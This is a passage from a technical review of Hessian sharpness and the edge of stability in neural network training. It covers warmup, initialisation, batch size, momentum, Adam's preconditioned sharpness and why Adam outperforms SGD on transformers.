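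BN also sped up training when the learning rate and sharpness were the same. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold was 12.5 for both networks, VGG-11 reached 99% training accuracy in 329 steps with BN and 1,782 without it. Lower sharpness during training cannot explain that difference, although the same learning rate may still rotate the two networks' weights by different amounts.

### Self-stabilisation

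The quadratic model correctly predicts that the oscillation starts, but not that it stops. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the missing part in the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let $\bar\theta$ be the point around which the weights oscillate, $u$ the top eigenvector there, and $x$ the current displacement along it. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta) + x\lambda_1 u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla\lambda_1.$$

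The middle term drives the oscillation. It changes sign at every step, so its effects cancel over time. The last term contains $\nabla\lambda_1$, the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, and it does not cancel because $x^2$ is positive whether $x$ is positive or negative. Each gradient step therefore moves the weights towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

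Let $y = \lambda_1 - 2/\eta$ be the distance of the sharpness above the threshold. Let $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla\lambda_1$ measure how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness. Damian and colleagues derive the approximate updates

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla\lambda_1\|^2 x_t^2\right),$$

which produce a cycle with four stages:

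1. While $x$ is tiny, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes the threshold, $y$ is positive, and each step flips the sign of $x$ and makes it longer.
3. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\|\nabla\lambda_1\|^2$, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When the sharpness drops below the threshold, $x$ shrinks again, and the cycle restarts.

The two-parameter loss $L = \frac{1}{2}(200 + 100w)x^2 - 0.02w$ follows these updates exactly. The curvature along $x$ is $200 + 100w$, and lowering the loss along $w$ raises it. With $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold is 200. Starting from $w = 0$ and $x = 0.0002$, the curvature rises by 0.02 per step and reaches about 204 after a little over 200 steps. By then $|x|$ has grown a hundredfold, to 0.02, where the upward and downward effects on the curvature are equal. $|x|$ keeps growing until the curvature falls back to 200, and peaks at about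 0.07, where the oscillation adds almost 0.5 to the loss. $|x|$ then shrinks as the curvature continues down to about 196, which it reaches roughly 90 steps after its high point, before rising again.

In this example the only lasting way to lower the loss is to raise the curvature, so progress stops at the threshold. A network has many other directions and keeps moving along those. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent then approximately minimises the loss subject to the constraint $\lambda_1 \le 2/\eta$. Their proof assumes progressive sharpening and covers only the case in which a single eigenvalue is near the threshold, though often several are. In the small tanh network with a squared-error loss, Cohen and colleagues saw each of the top six eigenvalues rise to just above $2/\eta$. With cross-entropy, some of the smaller of these levelled off below it.

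### Catapults at the start of training

The same feedback can act in a single burst if the first steps are already too large. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect and found a model simple enough to solve, which *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) also works through. Consider a linear network with two layers of weights, $u$ and $v$, each with $n$ entries, and the output $f = u\cdot v/\sqrt{n}$ on one example whose target is 0. Its curvature is $\lambda = (\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)/n$, and one step of gradient descent on $\frac{1}{2}f^2$ gives

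$$f_{t+1} = f_t\left(1 - \eta\lambda_t + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^2}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_t = -(4 - \eta\lambda_t)\,\eta f_t^2/n.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is between 2 and 4, the output $f$ at first grows at every step, but the curvature $\lambda$ falls by an amount proportional to $f^2$. In a wide network this drop is negligible until $f$ is about as large as $\sqrt{n}$, which takes on the order of $\log n$ steps.

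Take $n = 100$, $\eta = 1$, an initial curvature of 3 and an initial output of 1:

| Step | Output $f$ | Curvature $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The loss rises more than eightyfold, then the curvature drops below the threshold of 2 and training converges. The final network is very flat because of the learning rate, which a plot of only the final curvature would not show. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of tiny catapults. Warmup avoids the large initial burst.

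### Central flows

The step-by-step motion at the edge of stability becomes chaotic when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled the path averaged over the oscillations. Averaging the Taylor expansion above removes the middle term, because the average of $x$ is zero, and leaves the average of $x^2$, written $\sigma^2$. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the averaged path follows

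$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla\lambda_1(\theta)\right], \qquad \sigma^2(t) = \frac{-2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla\lambda_1}{\|\nabla\lambda_1\|^2}.$$

$\sigma^2$ is the only value that holds the sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$, where the push from the oscillations cancels progressive sharpening, so it is not fitted to data. In the two-parameter example it equals $0.0004 = 0.02^2$, which matches the balance point of $x = 0.02$. When the sharpness is below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation reduces to the gradient flow. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the oscillations in all those directions replaces $\sigma^2$, and the penalty becomes $\frac{1}{2}\nabla\langle H, \Sigma\rangle$, where the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries.

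They tested the equation on six architectures, including a ResNet, two transformers and an LSTM (a recurrent network for sequences). They trained the image networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 and the sequence networks on a sorting task. In an image transformer trained at $\eta = 0.01$, the top eigenvalue reached 200 around step 2,900 and the next one around step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from the gradient flow. The equation also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The smoothed loss is the loss on the central flow plus $\sigma^2/\eta$, which is 0.04 in the two-parameter example.

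The match worsens at large learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU or other kinks. It is usually better for squared error than for cross-entropy. The derivation is informal and does not cover momentum or mini-batches. The computation is feasible only for small networks.

Central flows separate two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves the weights faster but also confines them to flatter regions, where $\lambda_1 \le 2/\eta$. The confinement slows descent, because the component of the gradient that would raise $\lambda_1$ no longer lowers the loss. In the full-batch experiments of Cohen and colleagues, larger rates still usually trained faster as long as the run did not diverge, so the faster movement outweighed the slowdown from confinement.

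### Momentum and mini-batch noise

Momentum changes the threshold, which at $\beta = 0.9$ is $3.8/\eta$ with ordinary momentum. With Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient a little ahead of the current weights, it is $(2+2\beta)/((1+2\beta)\eta)$, or about $1.36/\eta$. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness rose to the matching threshold and then levelled off or oscillated around it.

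This simple rule does not hold for SGD with mini-batches. The full-batch sharpness does not always settle, and the learning rate alone does not determine its value, though it tends to be lower with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Cohen and colleagues found a looser balance when they trained the tanh network with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32. After the early phase, the run had moved to a region where these settings were just about usable, and a typical step sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the expected training loss. From the same weights, a step with half the batch size or twice the learning rate would have raised the loss consistently, while a step with twice the batch size or half the learning rate would have lowered it consistently.

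Later work has looked for a measure of curvature to replace sharpness in mini-batch training. In 2024, Andreyev and Beneventano proposed batch sharpness, the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over mini-batches. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), batch sharpness levels off at $2/\eta$ during SGD, while the full-batch sharpness stays lower.

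An example with two mini-batches shows how the gap can arise. Suppose one mini-batch has the loss $10x^2$ and the other has $10y^2$, so each has a curvature of 20 along its own gradient. The full-batch loss is their average, which has a curvature of only 10 in both directions. At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. Every step on the first mini-batch flips the sign of $x$, and every step on the second flips the sign of $y$, so SGD is at the edge of stability even though the full-batch sharpness is only half the threshold.

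*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that a mini-batch loss can oscillate for reasons other than instability, so an oscillating loss curve does not prove that a run is at this edge. The effect of momentum also changes with batch size. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) therefore restricts its test to large batches, where the ordinary sharpness still works as a measure. The rule that sharpness equals $2/\eta$ is reliable for full-batch training, but for small batches it gives at best a rough upper limit.

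### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, so the relevant matrix is $PH$, where $P$ is diagonal with entries $1/(\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon)$. The largest eigenvalue of $PH$ is the preconditioned sharpness. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that in full-batch training it settles near

$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

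where $\beta_1$ is the decay rate of Adam's running average of gradients. At the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ this is $38/\eta$, ten times the threshold for ordinary momentum, because Adam multiplies each new gradient by $1 - \beta_1 = 0.1$ before adding it to the average.

The formula is exact on a quadratic only if $P$ stays constant, and Adam's $P$ changes at every step. The researchers therefore first trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with "frozen Adam", which kept one fixed $P$ taken from an earlier run. The preconditioned sharpness rose to $38/\eta$ and stopped. With ordinary Adam, it also rose to its threshold and stopped at every learning rate they tried, with $\beta_1$ varied and with the second decay rate, $\beta_2$, as low as 0.9. The result held for a convolutional network and for wide residual networks with and without BN. Seven related optimisers, including AdamW, settled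 at their own thresholds. At extremely small learning rates, though, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes stopped short of the threshold.

With frozen Adam, where $P$ is fixed, the raw sharpness ($\lambda_1$ of the Hessian itself) mostly stopped rising at the edge of stability, but with ordinary Adam it usually kept rising. If the curvature in some direction doubles, the oscillations there produce larger gradients, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ grows, and Adam shortens its steps enough to stay stable. Plain gradient descent cannot adapt its steps this way, so it cannot stay in a region that is too sharp for its learning rate. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier report of a VGG network that was 40 times sharper after training with an adaptive optimiser than with SGD. A difference in raw sharpness between two such networks mostly reflects the optimisers used.

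The effect is clearest in a simplified method that uses one adaptive step size for all parameters. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues found that this method's actual step size averages $2/\lambda_1$ at the edge of stability, whatever learning rate the user sets. That setting only controls how strongly the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. A higher learning rate often slows training at first, then speeds it up because the flatter regions allow longer steps.

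### Eigenvalues that shrank after a learning-rate cut

Ghorbani and colleagues compared the Hessian spectrum of a ResNet-32 just before and just after they cut the learning rate at step 40,000. The large eigenvalues shrank substantially, and the density fell everywhere except very close to zero. The sharpness should have risen, because a lower rate raises the threshold. The spectra were stable over time on both sides of the cut, so a brief disturbance cannot explain the change.

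The most likely cause is the cross-entropy loss, because the factor $p(1-p)$ in its Gauss-Newton term shrinks as $p$, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1. In a network that Cohen and colleagues trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, the sharpness fell near the end of training while the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton term without this factor kept rising. Progressive sharpening continued, but the network's growing confidence shrank the factor enough to lower the sharpness.

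Cutting the learning rate late in training could cause such a change quickly. With smaller steps, the weights jitter less along the steep directions, the loss drops, and the network fits its training images more confidently. Label smoothing limits the effect in Ghorbani and colleagues' runs, but moving an image from $p = 0.5$ to the ideal value of about 0.91 still cuts the factor about threefold.

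The timing of the cut matters too. Cohen and colleagues also cut the learning rate in runs with cross-entropy, and the sharpness rose, so the loss function alone does not produce the drop. Ghorbani and colleagues made their cut after about 100 passes through the data, when the remaining gradient was probably small. Progressive sharpening is proportional to both the gradient and the learning rate, so a quick drop caused by confidence could easily hide a slow rise.

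Weight scale cannot explain why the eigenvalues shrank after the learning rate was cut. In a normalised network with weight decay, a lower learning rate eventually makes the weights smaller, which raises the raw eigenvalues. Mini-batch noise may have contributed, since SGD does not hold the full-batch sharpness at a fixed value before the cut. Repeating the cut with a squared-error loss, which has no factor that depends on confidence, would test the confidence explanation. If that explanation is right, the eigenvalues should then rise, or at least not shrink.

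### The learning rate as a confounder

These results weaken any argument that uses a mid-training spectrum to explain why a network trains fast. Suppose someone trains the same network twice with full batches, at learning rates of 0.16 and 0.016. At the edge of stability, the first run has a sharpness of about 12.5 and the second about 125. If the first also trains faster, it will seem that a flatter loss speeds up training, although both runs have the same loss function and differ only in learning rate. Now suppose only the first network has BN, and the researcher chose the higher rate because BN allowed it. BN will then seem to have flattened the loss. Yao and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately, so their comparison has the same problem, though the effect should be weaker because they used mini-batches.

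Dividing by the $K$-th eigenvalue, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with $\zeta$, does not fully remove the problem. If a high learning rate holds several eigenvalues at the threshold, they become almost equal, and the ratio falls towards 1. At a lower rate, fewer may reach the threshold, and the largest can be greater relative to the rest. Nobody appears to have measured how much $\zeta$ changes with the learning rate alone.

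The learning rate does not explain every spectrum, though. In the experiment with full-dataset BN statistics, Ghorbani and colleagues divided the learning rate by 100, yet the two networks they compared had about the same $\lambda_1$. If the other network kept the usual rate, its threshold of $2/\eta$ was 100 times lower, so at least one of the networks was far from its threshold. The cause of their different outliers remains open.

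Sharpness before the first step and sharpness along the gradient flow do not depend on the learning rate. Along the gradient flow, the sharpness of Cohen and colleagues' VGG-11 without BN had passed 2,400 by 37% accuracy, whereas the version with BN peaked at 2,228 over all of training. This is weak evidence that BN reduces progressive sharpening, even though the network with BN started ten times sharper. These are raw eigenvalues, so differences in weight scale could account for some of the gap. Following the gradient flow also takes a lot of computation, because the steps have to shrink as the curvature grows, and Cohen and colleagues had to stop before training finished for two of the three standard networks.

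## Warmup, initialisation and batch size

Sharpness measured before the first step can show that a planned learning rate is too high. Gilmer and colleagues build on this idea to give a single explanation of why warmup, normalisation, careful initialisation and gradient clipping (shortening any gradient longer than a set limit) work. In their account, all four lower $\lambda_1$ early in training, so the network can train at a higher learning rate.

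### A network that diverges in three steps

The experiments covered 28-layer wide ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and six-layer transformers. The transformers learned either to predict text from LM1B, a large English corpus, or to translate English into German. Most runs used SGD with momentum. In runs with warmup, the learning rate rose linearly from zero to its peak and then decayed. The team measured $\lambda_1$ with the Lanczos algorithm, usually in 40 to 45 steps.

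The clearest case is the wide ResNet without BN. At a learning rate of 0.1, it diverged within three steps. With 1,000 steps of warmup to the same peak, its sharpness fell gradually and it trained normally. It also trained without warmup after the MetaInit algorithm rescaled its initial weights. That run started very flat, then sharpened until $\lambda_1$ hovered around $2/\eta$. Multiplying all the default initial weights by 1.5 made the network sharper than it was at the default initialisation. Without warmup, it then diverged at any rate above 0.01, but with warmup it trained.

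Gilmer and colleagues explain warmup as a series of small catapults. Raising the learning rate slowly keeps it only slightly above $2/\lambda_1$, so the weights move to flatter regions without diverging. In their measurements, $\lambda_1$ stayed close to $2/\eta$ for much of the warmup, whatever its length. In a 1,000-step warmup to a learning rate of 0.1, $\lambda_1$ would be about 40 halfway through and 20 at the end.

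With a momentum of 0.9, the full-batch threshold would be $3.8/\eta$, so a sharpness near $2/\eta$ looks too low. Mini-batch noise probably accounts for the difference. In the wide ResNet without BN, the sharpness was well below $2/\eta$ with batches of 32 images and approached it with batches of 2,048.

### Warmup against special initialisation

Dauphin and Schoenholz (2019), in *MetaInit*, looked for starting points where the gradient changes little after one step. Their measure, the gradient quotient, is

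$$GQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\frac{g_j(\theta - g)}{g_j(\theta)} - 1\right|,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for parameter $j$ and $N$ is the number of parameters. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If a step changes the gradient from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, the quotient is 0.5. The algorithm adjusts only the overall length of each weight matrix, and it uses random inputs and labels, so it needs no training data. For a ResNet-50 it took 11 minutes on eight GPUs, a little under 1% of the training time.

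Two related methods also rescale the starting weights. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) chose the scale to stop gradients from exploding or vanishing, and trained residual networks of up to 10,000 layers without normalisation. *GradInit* (Zhu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) adjusted the norm of each layer's weights to minimise the loss after a single step of SGD or Adam, which let the original transformer train for translation without warmup.

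Gilmer and colleagues set simple remedies against these methods. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Network | Warmup or clipping | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet without BN, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% (warmup) | 97.1% (MetaInit) |
| ResNet-50 without BN, ImageNet | 76.2% (warmup) | 76.0% (Fixup), 76.0% (MetaInit), 76.2% (GradInit) |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.65% (clipping) | 94.85% (GradInit) |
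| Transformer without layer normalisation, translation | 27.10 (warmup, clipping, initial weights × 0.25) | 27.01 (layer normalisation) |

The scores for the special initialisations come from the original papers, which used different training recipes. MetaInit's 76.0% was for a ResNet-50 with the Swish activation function, and with ReLU it reached 75.4%. The ResNet-50 run listed under warmup also used gradient clipping and dropout, so the table does not show the effect of warmup alone. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little here.

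A weak baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is, as happened in the DenseNet comparison. Zhu and colleagues compared GradInit with a run that clipped gradients to a length of 1 and reached 93.97% accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues noticed that the gradients typically had a length of about 5, so the clipping had in effect cut the learning rate fivefold. Raising the limit to 6 closed about three quarters of the gap with GradInit.

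A flat start also helped only briefly. The sharpness of a DenseNet initialised with GradInit began far below the stability threshold, but within a few steps it matched that of a network trained with warmup. Similarly, after 3,000 steps the gradient quotient depended almost entirely on the learning rate, whether or not the network had started from MetaInit.

Initialisation can still matter more than the table suggests. Dauphin and Schoenholz trained a 28-layer network without shortcuts or BN on CIFAR-10. With untuned starting weights, its test error was 90%, which is chance level. MetaInit cut this to 3.7%, below the 6.0% for the same network with BN. Gilmer and colleagues also acknowledge that better initialisation might have a lasting effect on smaller eigenvalues, which they did not track.

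### Cases that do not fit

Some networks diverged even though their sharpness started below the stability threshold of $2/\eta$. This happened to transformers with layer normalisation and, at some learning rates, to the wide ResNet initialised with MetaInit. In these runs the sharpness rose rapidly during the first steps and crossed the threshold, and then training diverged. One wide ResNet diverged at around step 90. Sharpness at initialisation is therefore only a rough guide to whether a design will train.

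Gilmer and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that every successful run had reached a region where $\lambda_1$ was at most about $2/\eta$. But a run that stayed well above this threshold would have diverged, so the pattern would appear whatever had made training succeed. Changing the starting point or the warmup and measuring how $\lambda_1$ responds gives better evidence that the remedies work through sharpness.

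Their preprint also says that transformers trained on LM1B are an exception to progressive sharpening, while the published version says only that many models sharpen. The published version also specifies that the DenseNet in which BN raised the initial sharpness was a less stable variant with altered pooling layers.

Warmup is not always useful or sufficient. The wide ResNet with BN and the common form of ResNet-50 gained nothing from it because their loss was already flat enough. The translation transformer without layer normalisation started with a gradient norm of about $10^{20}$. Even with warmup, it did not train until the researchers divided its initial weights by four.

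### How warmup lowers the sharpness

Whether warmup has to reduce the sharpness depends on how the sharpness would change on its own. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) distinguished two cases in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* by training small fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full batches.

Networks with small initial outputs start in a flat region and sharpen naturally. Warmup raises the learning rate $\eta$, so the threshold $2/\eta$ falls until it meets the rising sharpness $\lambda_1$. The loss then goes through small, repeated catapults that each lower the sharpness by self-stabilisation, and $\lambda_1$ stays close to $2/\eta$ until warmup ends. Gilmer and colleagues had seen this pattern.

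Networks with large initial outputs start with high sharpness, which then falls naturally. If the learning rate rises quickly, it crosses the stability threshold before the sharpness has fallen far enough, and one or more large catapults follow. In a 64-step warmup to a target of $32/\lambda_1$, sixteen times the initial threshold, the learning rate crossed the threshold within ten steps, and the sharpness then dropped abruptly. With a longer warmup, the catapults came later and were milder, partly because the sharpness had more time to fall on its own.

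Kalra and Barkeshli trained wide ResNets over a grid of target learning rates and warmup lengths. Longer warmup allowed higher target rates. In runs well away from divergence, however, test accuracy depended mainly on the target rate and hardly at all on warmup length. Networks that started flat reached their best accuracy without warmup, and adding it only widened the range of target rates that worked well.

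Starting warmup from a learning rate of zero wastes steps. About ten evaluations of the loss are enough to estimate the lowest learning rate at which the loss rises. If that rate is 0.04 and the target is 0.1, starting a 1,000-step warmup at 0.04 saves about 400 steps. In experiments, this saved up to half the warmup, though less near the point of divergence.

With Adam, the same mechanism acts on the preconditioned sharpness, which started at about $10^5$ to $10^6$ in their full-batch tests because some entries of the first gradient are close to zero and Adam divides by them. An early spike in the gradients also stays in the running average $\hat v$ for a long time and keeps later steps short, so Adam benefits more from a long warmup than SGD does. Gilmer and colleagues had found that Adam runs became unstable when the preconditioned sharpness crossed about $40/\eta$, close to the $38/\eta$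 that Cohen and colleagues later derived.

### A curvature bound that depends on the loss

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, supply a theory for networks that flatten early. They assume that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, in absolute value, satisfies

$$\|H(\theta)\| \le H_0 + H_1\,(L(\theta) - L^*),$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are constants. A high loss then permits high curvature, and as the loss falls, the bound tightens and the safe learning rate grows. They prove the condition for some simple networks, including a one-layer transformer, under restrictions on the weights.

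A fixed learning rate that is safe throughout training must be small enough for the largest curvature, which occurs at the start. On a convex loss, training at such a rate can take on the order of $H_1\Delta^2/\varepsilon$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, where $\Delta$ is the initial gap $L - L^*$. A rate of $1/(10H_0 + 20H_1(L - L^*))$ rises as the loss falls and takes at most $40(H_0/\varepsilon + H_1)D^2$ steps, where $D$ is the initial distance to the nearest minimum. In this bound, $H_1$ no longer multiplies $1/\varepsilon$, so the advantage over a fixed rate grows with the initial loss.

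The two-weight network with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$ does not need warmup if its weights start near zero and stay equal, $w_1 = w_2 = w$. The sharpness is $1 - w^2$ at first, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 while the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. After that it equals $3w^2 - 1$ and rises to 2 at the minimum. A learning rate that is safe at the end of this run is therefore also safe at the beginning. The theory justifies warmup only when the curvature is higher early in training than later.

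Alimisis and colleagues tested the relationship on language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. During much of early training, their estimate of curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, the early flattening covered about 20% of the total fall in the loss and ended at the same loss for every learning rate they tried. But the estimate divides the difference between two successive gradients by the length of the step, and each gradient comes from a different mini-batch. Some of the measured curvature is therefore sampling noise, which very short steps magnify.

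To test this in practice, they divided the planned learning rate by $\max(1, L/C)$, where $L$ is the current mini-batch loss and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C = 4$, a loss of 10 gives 40% of the planned rate, and warmup ends when the loss falls to 4. In language models and a small image transformer, trained with Adam or AdamW, this matched a tuned linear warmup, and both did better than training without warmup. The proofs cover only gradient descent and SGD, so these results are encouraging but do not confirm the theory.

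### Curvature limits the gain from larger batches

Larger batches give less noisy gradients, which usually allows a higher learning rate and fewer steps. Many processors can share the work of one large batch, so fewer steps can mean faster training. A low stability threshold can prevent this gain. Gilmer and colleagues trained three wide ResNets with batches of 16 to 4,096 images, tried learning rates from 0.001 to 1 for each, and counted the steps to 85% validation accuracy.

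The network with BN had the lowest curvature. As the batch size grew, its best learning rate rose almost in proportion, and the number of steps it needed fell almost as fast. The network without BN and with initial weights multiplied by 1.5 had the highest curvature and hardly gained from larger batches. Its best learning rate stayed around 0.003, nearly always the highest that did not diverge. The paper suggests using this as a diagnostic, because a best learning rate right at the edge of divergence probably means that curvature is limiting training speed.

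### The noisy quadratic model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, asked how much of this behaviour follows from a quadratic bowl with noisy gradients. They assume that the noise is independent along each eigenvector, with variance $c_i/B$ for batches of $B$ examples. Direction $i$ then contributes, on average,

$$\underbrace{(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\,L_i(0)}_{\text{remaining initial error}} + \underbrace{\left(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\right)\frac{\eta c_i}{2B(2-\eta\lambda_i)}}_{\text{noise}}$$

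to the loss after $t$ steps, where $L_i(0)$ is its initial contribution. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term faster but raises the floor set by the second. A larger batch lowers the floor.

Take two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, noise variances equal to the eigenvalues, and an initial loss of 0.5 in each. Choosing the best constant learning rate for every batch size, plain SGD reaches a loss of 0.01 as follows:

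| Batch size | Best learning rate | Steps | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 8,770 | 8,770 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 220 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 123 | 123,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 104 | 1,040,000 |

Up to a batch size of about 10, increasing the batch size tenfold cuts the number of training steps almost tenfold. Beyond about 100, the stability threshold of 2 limits the learning rate, so larger batches do little to reduce the number of steps. The transition happens at the critical batch size.

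Momentum helps only at large batch sizes. At a batch size of 10,000, a learning rate of 2 with $\beta = 0.74$ needs 23 steps instead of 104. At a batch size of 1, noise forces a tiny learning rate, and momentum then acts like plain SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/(1-\beta)$, which could be used without momentum.

Preconditioning speeds up learning along flat directions but also amplifies their noise. Zhang and colleagues study preconditioners $H^{-p}$, where $p = 0$ is SGD and $p = 1$ is Newton's method. As $p$ increases, the condition number falls from $\kappa$ to $\kappa^{1-p}$, but the noise floor rises. Larger batches offset the extra noise, so stronger preconditioners should benefit more from them.

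For their own predictions they used 10,000 directions with eigenvalues $1, \frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{3}, \dots$, which resembled the estimated spectrum of a small convolutional network. They assumed that the noise variances equalled the eigenvalues, which held closely for the convolutional network and moderately well for a transformer. They also gave the initial error the same typical size in every direction. These choices make flat directions important by assumption, because the flattest 9,000 account for about a quarter of the initial loss.

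They tested the predictions on five architectures, including a VGG and a ResNet with BN and a two-layer transformer, and tuned separately for each optimiser and batch size. Momentum matched plain SGD at small batches and needed fewer steps at large ones, as predicted. Adam extended the useful range of batch sizes further, and K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer, extended it furthest. Adam and K-FAC sometimes also needed fewer steps at the smallest batches. In the ResNet-32, the differences between optimisers became much smaller when the target was training accuracy instead of validation accuracy.

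The model's successes are mostly in predicting order and shape, and many badly conditioned spectra would lead to the same predictions. Its spectrum is fixed, so it also cannot show how warmup raises the cap on the learning rate. It is therefore better at predicting which optimisers gain from larger batches than at predicting the highest usable learning rate.

### Batch size in language-model pretraining

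Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) apply the same reasoning to newer optimisers for language models in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They tuned five of them separately at each batch size, with a fixed budget of 1.7 billion tokens (pieces of text). SOAP, which combines Adam with Shampoo's matrix rescaling, gave the lowest loss at batches of 128,000 to one million tokens. At two million, Shampoo gave the lowest loss and SOAP came third.

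In the noisy quadratic model, the ranking of SGD and Newton's method can provably reverse as the batch size grows, even with perfect tuning. This can happen when one direction is steep and free of noise and the other is flat and noisy. Newton's method multiplies the noise in the flat direction by $1/\lambda_i$, so SGD does better with single examples. Very large batches remove the noise, and Newton's method then does better.

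Their most direct test measured how much of the harm from a larger batch occurs in the sharpest directions. They took checkpoints from a run with the optimiser Muon, increased the batch 16-fold, and raised the learning rate fourfold. In some copies of the run, they kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, as measured after Muon's rescaling. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 8% of training when they started from steps 1,000 to 9,000. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%. From steps 11,000 and 12,000, when the learning rate was decaying, neither choice made a significant difference. They had chosen directions by curvature alone, and they suspect the late failure came from ignoring the noise.

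## Why Adam trains transformers faster than SGD

Larger batches favour stronger preconditioners on any badly conditioned loss, but Adam's advantage over SGD also depends heavily on the architecture. The two optimisers do about equally well on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as VGG and ResNet, but SGD does much worse on transformers. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2024) examines the Hessian to explain this difference.

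Initial estimates of the full Hessian spectrum for two CNNs and three transformers did not separate the two groups. Every spectrum developed the usual bulk and outliers during training, and the transformers' outliers were not unusually large. The full spectrum, which researchers had used to explain batch normalisation, therefore could not explain the gap between Adam and SGD.

### Spectra of separate weight matrices

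A CNN is a stack of similar layers, whereas a transformer combines weight matrices that do different jobs. In an attention layer, separate matrices compute a query, a key and a value for each position in the text, and each position draws most on the values of positions whose keys match its query. Other matrices turn words into vectors or process attention's output. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these matrices need different learning rates, which Adam, unlike SGD, can provide.

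To check this, they took the part of the Hessian that belongs to one weight matrix at a time and estimated its spectrum. They then compared every pair of spectra with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. These are the averages before training:

| Model | Average distance between blocks | SGD compared with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Two CNNs (ResNet-18, VGG-16) | about 0.1 | about equal |
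| GPT-2, already pretrained | 18.8 | slower, similar final loss |
| MLP-Mixer | 34.9 | worse |
| BERT | 53.4 | much worse |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 83.2 | much worse |
| ViT-base | 286.4 | much worse |

GPT-2 and BERT are language models, and ViT-base is an image transformer. The standard Jensen-Shannon distance cannot exceed 1, so these figures must be on another scale and are useful only for comparison with one another. Zhang and colleagues call the large differences block heterogeneity.

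Transformers differ from CNNs in many other ways, so the table alone is weak evidence about the cause. Two of the tests show that the gap can occur without attention. In a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each layer by a constant to make the blocks less alike. The more heterogeneous the network became, the further SGD's test accuracy fell behind Adam's, even with the best learning rate for each. SGD also did worse than Adam on MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built from fully connected layers, which was heterogeneous without any rescaling.

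Heterogeneity also tends to shrink during training. It fell in ViT-base, and SGD did better there when it started from weights taken halfway through. GPT-2 shows a similar difference between pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), although fine-tuning also starts from a lower loss, which alone could help SGD.

Zhang and colleagues divided each block's plotted spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue. This makes the shapes easy to compare but removes the differences in scale, which are needed to show that one learning rate cannot suit every block. For example, the spectrum of a block with eigenvalues 100 and 1 has the same shape as that of a block with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, but their best learning rates differ by a factor of 100.

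### The same eigenvalues in different blocks

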